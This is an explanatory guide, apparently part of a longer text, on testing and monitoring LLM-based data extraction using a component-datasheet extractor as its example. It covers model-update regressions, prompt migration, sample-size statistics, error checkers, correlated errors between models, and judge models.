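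They then looked for a signal that would predict which answers had flipped. On multiple-choice questions, the best practical signal was the new model's confidence. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model was less confident on a flipped question than on an unflipped one 82–85% of the time. But a company doesn't know which of the old model's production answers were correct. When questions the old model had answered incorrectly were included, the figure fell to 59–63%, where 50% is chance, because confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong. On code and harder mathematics, measures of how differently the two models rated the same text added information more often. No signal worked best for every task and update.

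Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. In three cases, selecting those items with signals that compared the two models repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, because the old model got some items wrong that the new one had right. They picked the signals after seeing the results, and most require access to a model's internal calculations, which hosted services do not provide. A set of datasheets with known answers is still the more dependable way to find the flips.

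### One prompt across successive models

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model, using six model families from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the grades with human ones. With the simple prompt, the model gave a grade directly. With the rubric prompt, it rated how well the passage answered a list of questions, and software derived a grade from the ratings. The table shows the share of grades that exactly matched the human grade on the 2019 set of queries.

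| Update | Simple prompt (%) | Rubric prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8 → 35.6 | 39.0 → 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1 → 42.8 | 47.9 → 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8 → 36.1 | 15.2 → 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 → 35.9 | 14.1 → 31.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 52.3 |

Switching to GPT-5 mini made one prompt perform much worse and the other better, so a single judgment of the model would have been wrong for one of the prompts.

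Yu and colleagues report that this update lost 28.0% of the correct grades under the simple prompt. The loss must have been larger, because overall accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points, and losing 28% of the formerly correct grades would lower it by 17 points at most. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all grades, which makes the negative-flip rate, the share of formerly correct grades that were lost, almost 50%. By the same calculation, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost nearly 30% of the formerly correct grades, even though accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points.

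Switching back to an older model also introduces errors. Under the simple prompt, switching from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 changed 21.8% of all grades from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade. A company that switches to an older model to save money needs the same test as one that upgrades.

Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to look for the causes of new errors by comparing the reasoning of successive Gemini Flash models. It classified 18.3% of the new errors under the rubric prompt as sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it. They checked only 50 of its diagnoses by hand. Grades are also partly a matter of opinion, so a mismatch with one human grade is weaker evidence of an error than a wrong voltage would be. Repeating the Gemini runs three times changed average accuracy very little, but they do not report how many individual grades changed between repeats.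 Some of the grade changes between models may be ordinary variation, especially after small updates such as Gemini 3.7 to 3.8, where only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong under the simple prompt.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

Developers can often repair a prompt that a model update breaks. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how their company, Tursio, repaired the prompts for a search product that turns questions into database operations. Tursio had built these prompts for GPT-4-32k.

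| Model and prompts | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, old prompts | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, old prompts | 98 |
| GPT-4.5-preview, old prompts | 97.3 |
| GPT-4.1, new prompts | 100 |

Both newer models invented column names and left out sorting that a question implied. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the company's parser could not process. The old prompt for extracting filters was a short instruction with demonstrations. The new one kept demonstrations but stated rules that GPT-4-32k had inferred, such as the exact output format and what to return when the question contains no filter. OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated ones.

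The two scores of 100% are less impressive because the developers had adjusted the prompts until those tests passed. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how many tests the suite contained or how the new prompts did on unseen questions. They also built another set of 110 questions from production use for future migrations. Their first migration took about two months, and they estimate about two weeks for later ones.

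The datasheet prompt could fail the same way if it relied on demonstrations alone to show that a missing RoHS statement means null. An older model might infer the rule from them, but its successor might apply it only when the prompt states it.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Vendors often give a model both a general name and a dated one. The general name, such as `gpt-4o`, can later refer to a newer version, while the dated name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, refers to a single release. Pinning means using the dated name, so that the model changes only when the application's developer changes it.

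Server faults can change a pinned model's output even when customers change nothing on their side. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three such faults in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and another put stray characters into the output.

Chishti and colleagues therefore want each company to write a contract for its own application, with measurable limits for each kind of risk. Their example requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all JSON to follow the required format and no security violations. A gate blocks a new model if it misses the limit in any category, even if its overall average has improved.

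In their own small trial of the idea, Chishti and colleagues entered 25 prompts by hand into Anthropic's chat website for seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each three to five times. Login and SQL functions stayed stable across models, while JSON tasks changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata. One function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one test the next day. They suspect a silent change at Anthropic, but random sampling explains the difference equally well, since the website gave them no control over temperature or version.

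A pinned version of a hosted model also has an end date. According to Tripathi and colleagues, OpenAI announced on 6 June 2024 that it would retire GPT-4-32k in a year. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, and on 14 April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire that model in three months. A team that needs two months to migrate its prompts would have had one month to spare. A company that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely, but it also has to keep the serving software and settings it tested with the model.

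## Testing a prompt-based pipeline before relying on it

A general benchmark can help a company choose a model, but it doesn't show how well the model will handle the company's own documents. Badagi, Sen and colleagues make this point in *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for business software built on language models. For the datasheet extractor, the company needs to know how often an unreviewed record contains an error that matters.

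### Errors, costs and limits

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends listing the possible failures first and then attaching tests to each. A list for the datasheet extractor might look like this, with invented limits:

| Error in an accepted record | Likely consequence | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or temperature limit too generous, or a false claim of RoHS compliance | A circuit fails, or the company cannot legally sell the product | 1% |
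| Limit too strict | An engineer overlooks a suitable part | 3% |
| Value missing although the datasheet gives it | Someone has to look it up | 5% |

The limits should be based on costs. Suppose checking a record by hand costs €3 and a serious error, the kind in the first row, costs €300 on average. Checking then pays off if the record's chance of a serious error is above 3 / 300 = 1%. If reviewers find only three-quarters of the errors, the break-even point rises to about 1.3%.

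A test should count missing values separately from wrong ones, because a developer who looks only for wrong values will overlook the missing ones. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification for Early-Stage, Pre-Schematic Embedded System Design* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 five datasheets at once, totaling about 223,000 tokens. The model left out several required properties even though it had a list of what to look for, and omitted more as the number of datasheets grew.

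### The test set

The developer needs two sets of datasheets with hand-checked records. They use the development set to write the prompt, choose demonstrations and tune the checks, and don't open the test set until that work is finished. Close variants of a part should go into the same set, since a prompt tuned on one will probably do well on the other.

The test set has to be a random sample of production datasheets if the developer wants to estimate the error rate in production. Difficult cases, such as poor scans or datasheets that cover several parts, may be too rare in a random sample to measure accurately, so they belong in a separate test set with its own results. If scans make up 10% of production and the model makes serious errors on 8% of scans and 1% of other datasheets, the overall rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%. On a test set that was half scans, the measured rate would be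 about 4.5%.

The answer key needs checking too. When human annotators reviewed Gurram's receipt data, 21% of the automatic scorer's "errors" that they examined were correct values. A second person should check every mismatch between the model's output and the key, and a sample of the matches in case both are wrong.

### What 300 datasheets can show

Suppose the extractor makes no serious error on 300 independent datasheets. Its true error rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

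(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of items. Finding no errors in 30 datasheets only shows that the rate is below about 10%.

With six errors in 300, the observed rate is 2%. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate, where r is the observed rate, n the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

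(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is 0.9% to 4.3%. The more familiar formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), gives 0.4% to 3.6%, and for a run with no errors it gives 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals fail on small test sets and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

With a limit of 1%, an extractor that makes no errors passes. Seven or more errors put the whole interval above the limit, so the extractor fails. One to six errors are inconclusive. A good extractor often won't pass this test, because one with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors. A test that allows one error needs about 475 datasheets, and one that allows two needs about 630. The developer has to choose the size in advance, because adding datasheets until the result looks good would give a bad extractor extra chances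 to pass.

### Comparing two prompts

While still working on the development set, the developer may want to know whether prompt B is better than prompt A. McNemar's test works like the comparison of two models on identical items: it counts only the items on which the prompts differ in correctness and treats each one as a coin toss. Where b items favour one prompt and c favour the other, the exact two-sided p-value is:

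p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c), where m is the smaller of b and c

If B fixes 14 records and breaks 4, p is 3.1%, so equally good prompts would rarely produce such an uneven split. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a slightly less strict version called mid-p for sets of 15 to 100 items. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 1.9% here.

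A developer who tries many prompts will eventually find one that looks better by luck. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) therefore adjusted its p-values with the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. If B's result was the best of five comparisons, its p-value rises from 3.1% to about 15%, which is weak evidence.

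The test also counts every change equally, so the developer should compare serious errors separately.

### Items that are not independent

Three hundred fields from 60 datasheets tell the developer less than 300 fields from 300 datasheets, because one misreading can spoil several fields. The design effect measures the loss. With m fields per datasheet and a correlation ρ between errors in the same datasheet:

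design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five fields per datasheet and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2, close to what Gurram measured on receipts and forms. The 300 fields then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and a run with no errors shows only that the error rate is below 2%. It is simpler to treat each datasheet as one item and count it as wrong if it contains any serious error.

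Repeated runs do not replace new datasheets. Running 30 datasheets ten times each gives 300 results but still only 30 datasheets. If the model gives the same answer every time and makes no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still 9.5%. Repeats are useful for finding records that change between runs.

### What a checker does to the error rate

An extractor that fails the test may still be usable with a checker that sends suspicious records to a person. Let e be the share of records that are wrong, c the share of wrong records that the checker catches, and f the share of right records that it flags by mistake. The checker accepts e(1 − c) wrong records and (1 − e)(1 − f) right ones, so:

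error rate among accepted records = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

share sent to review = ec + (1 − e)f

With 5% errors, a catch rate of 80% and 2% false alarms, 10,000 records divide like this:

| | Accepted | Sent to review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

About 1.1% of the accepted records are wrong, just over the 1% limit, and 5.9% of all records go to review. The checker would have to catch about 91% of the errors to lower the error rate among accepted records to 0.5%.

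A checker's catch rate is hard to measure because a test set contains few errors. At a 5% error rate, 300 datasheets contain about 15 errors. If the checker catches 12 of them, the Wilson interval for its catch rate is 55% to 93%, and the error rate among accepted records could be from 0.4% to 2.4%. Planting errors in correct records, for example by changing 5.5 to 6.5, gives the checker more errors to catch, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The final test should therefore run the complete pipeline and count the serious errors in the records it accepts.

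### Rules, source text and the model's own signals

Rule-based checks are easy to run and rarely raise false alarms, but they catch only certain errors. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a language model extracted data from ultrasound reports. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and rules could detect most of the mistakes. It got only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields right, and the wrong values were well formed, so a schema check would accept them.

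A rule that compares counts can find missing data. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), a system that designs circuit boards, compares the number of pins it reads from a datasheet with the number the chip package should have. It sends any mismatch to a person for repair.

Looking up a value in the source works better if the program also checks the label beside it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of an invoice total, where the words "Total Due:" before the number get a weight of 0.40 and the number itself gets 0.30. For the QV3318, the program would find 6.5 V in the datasheet beside "Absolute maximum input voltage" and flag the mismatch.

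Two papers from 2026 compared such signals on DocILE, a collection of real invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) used Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and *Beyond Logprobs* used GPT-4o. The table shows how often a correct field scored higher than a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

| Signal | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
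|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 73.6 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| Agreement over five runs | 72.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
| Match with the scanned text, and scan quality | not measured | not measured | 89.6 |
| Trained combination of signals | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.8 |

Five runs cost five times as much as one and were hardly better at revealing errors than asking the model how sure it was. Repeated runs reveal only errors that vary from run to run, and taking a majority vote can make a frequent error more common. For example, if a model incorrectly writes 6.5 V in 60% of runs on a particular datasheet, a majority of five runs will be wrong 68% of the time.

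The trained combinations use outside evidence. Jin and colleagues' version checks whether the value appears on the page and whether it is where that field usually appears on similar invoices. Rules on formats and totals added little, because the wrong values were well formed. *Beyond Logprobs* has GPT-4o read each invoice twice, first with a prompt that lists the fields by name, which makes the model more likely to fill in absent fields, and then with a prompt to report what the document contains, which makes it more likely to miss something. A developer working with datasheets could copy this by using a second prompt to list every voltage with its label.

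A company needs to know how many fields it can accept without review. Jin and colleagues tested this on three document collections, allowing at most 10% errors among accepted fields. They could accept at most 0.4% of fields using five-run agreement and at most 7.0% using stated confidence, but 39% to 71% using the combination. The target was hard to meet because only 52% to 64% of the extracted fields were correct. An extractor that gets 95% of fields right would meet it without any checker.

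### Errors that different models share

A second model seems to offer a more independent check. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calculates that if two models err independently, the chance of both giving the same wrong answer is at most the product of their error rates. If each model has a 5% error rate, that chance is at most 0.25%.

Two models' real errors overlap much more than independent errors would. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted 384 fields from eight surgical papers. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on one or two fields, but both were wrong on 15. Some fields are harder for any reader. The paper doesn't report how often both models gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would have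 exposed between 10 and 25 of GPT-5.2's errors.

The paper also reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but the categories in its results table add up to 88.3%. In either case, someone would still have to work out which model was right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) did the same for GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model, though there were only 15 questions that both models got wrong.

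| Source | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 on the Helm leaderboard | 60 | 33 |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42 | 13 |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku | 67 | 31 |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which offers only a few wrong options, than to a question that asks for a number without listing options. But datasheets often print a tempting wrong number, such as 6.5 V, beside the correct one, so two models may still make the same mistake.

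*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. That percentage includes questions that Llama got right, which Kim and colleagues leave out, so the two results are compatible. A second model can catch many of the first model's errors even if the two often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

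Some pairs of models share more errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and scored each pair's shared errors from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers together, since similar texts compress better. The fifth of pairs with the most similar writing had an average shared-error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, but it does not make their errors independent.

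Adding models and taking a vote can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The best evidence on extraction comes from *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonar Pro and GPT-5.2 each extracted 22 fields from 91 papers on brain imaging. All four agreed on 45.6% of the answers, and 4.7% of those unanimous answers were wrong in meaning. Under exact matching, which also rejects harmless differences in wording, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time on simple fields, 73.2% on medium ones and 38.1% on complex ones, though the last figure is based on only 21 answers.

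Accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking three-to-one splits would have reduced review work by about 59%, assuming a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one. But the 4.7% that remains is well above the datasheet limit. It makes sense to send a record to a person when models disagree, but their agreement on a field that needs interpretation is not a good reason to skip the review. The developer should use the development set to count how many of the first model's serious errors the second one repeats.

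### Model judges

A model can also check the finished record against the datasheet, but such judges are much better at finding wrong content than missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes with single planted errors. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

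Listing the facts in the conversation and then checking the note for each one helped, but rewording the judge's prompt or taking votes did not. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with 2.7% false alarms. Another, which used a single call, caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. If 5% of notes had an omission, these checkers would reduce the rate among accepted notes only to 3.9% and 3.4%, respectively. A datasheet judge should likewise check a fixed list of fields instead of answering whether anything is missing.

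Some models used as judges flag almost everything. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if company accounts were consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, so a company using it would save almost no review work. In one run, the model caught every planted error and raised no false alarms, but it caught 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded as they are in real reports.

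A judge can also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave seven judges 42 faulty answers about whether document clauses were up to date. One judge flagged 24 of them but never for the right reason, while the best flagged all 42 and identified the fault in 34. A developer measuring a judge's catch rate should count only flags that name the real error, because a reviewer who receives the wrong explanation may dismiss the flag.

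Judge models can still improve the output on average. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model that reviewed and corrected extracted fields raised the share matching the answer key from 73.3% to 80.5%. As with a new prompt, the developer has to count how many correct values the judge makes wrong.

### Setting a confidence threshold

Most of these signals give a score, and the developer must decide how high it has to be before the program accepts a field. A low threshold accepts more fields and more errors. Gurram aimed for 10% errors but got 12.7% when training the score and choosing the threshold on the same Claude Sonnet 5 fields. Using separate documents for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2%, but also reduced the share of accepted fields from 41.6% to 26.6%.

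A method can meet its error target on average and still miss it in a particular deployment. On a larger set of receipts, the corrected method accepted 31.8% of fields with an average error rate of 9.6%, but it exceeded the 10% target in almost half of the random splits. A method that guarantees the target with 90% confidence accepted 17.1% of fields when it treated fields as independent, and 6.0% when it treated only whole documents as independent. The true error rates were probably lower, because the scorer was too strict. When three people checked 149 accepted fields from a similar version, they found two errors.

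A confidence threshold that works for one model may not suit another. On the same kind of receipts, Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence ranked a correct field above a wrong one 61.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for Sonnet 5. Haiku also used only 13 different confidence values.

Confidence scores can also become less reliable on new types of document. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence score for values extracted by Gemini 3 Flash. The score ranked correct values above wrong ones 94.0% of the time on familiar documents, but 61.1% and 78.3% of the time on two new kinds of form. A second score rated whether the system had found the right place on the page. Labelling about 120 fields from each new kind of form raised that score's ranking accuracy from 64.1% to 90.5% on one and from 67.5% to 82.9% on the other.

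### Running the datasheet extractor

For the datasheet task, the evidence favours cheap rules first, then a check of each value's label in the source, and then a second reading of the voltage and RoHS fields with a differently framed prompt. The program should send a record to a person in any of these cases:

- The label beside a value does not match the field, or the supporting sentence is not in the datasheet.
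- The two readings disagree on a field where an error would be serious.
- The record still fails validation after the last retry.
- The voltage or RoHS field is null, since the value may be somewhere the model did not look.

The program should reject kinds of documents that the test did not cover, such as datasheets in another language. The reviewer needs to see the value next to the source passage, and the program should record whether the reviewer changed the value.

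For each record, the log should contain the datasheet file and its version, the full prompt, the model's exact name and settings, the raw reply, every retry, the result of each check and the final decision. The developer can then trace a wrong voltage to its cause, and can test a new parser or rule on saved replies without calling the model again.

Errors found in production belong in a regression suite, a fixed collection of cases that the developer runs after every change. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, describe a tool that stores the accepted version's results on the suite and compares each new version's results with them. Some failures block the release, and others only produce a warning. They tested the tool on small text classifiers, not generative models. In one update, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 72.6%, but among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified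 correctly, the share unaffected by extra spaces fell from 69.1% to 44.7%.

A regression suite cannot replace the unopened test set. Once the developer has used a test datasheet to fix the prompt, it belongs in the suite, and the next acceptance test needs new datasheets. Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| Wording, demonstrations, schema or field descriptions | Regression suite, then new test datasheets before release |
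| Model, version, reasoning setting or serving software | The same, with repeated runs and new confidence thresholds |
| Parser or checking rule | Stored replies from the log, including records the old rule accepted |
| New manufacturer, language or source of scans | A random sample from the new source, and new thresholds |

A hosted model can also change without notice, so people should keep checking a random sample of accepted records. If they check 100 a month and find no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on that month's serious error rate is about 3%. Pooling three such months lowers the bound to about 1%, provided that the pipeline and the mix of datasheets stayed the same.
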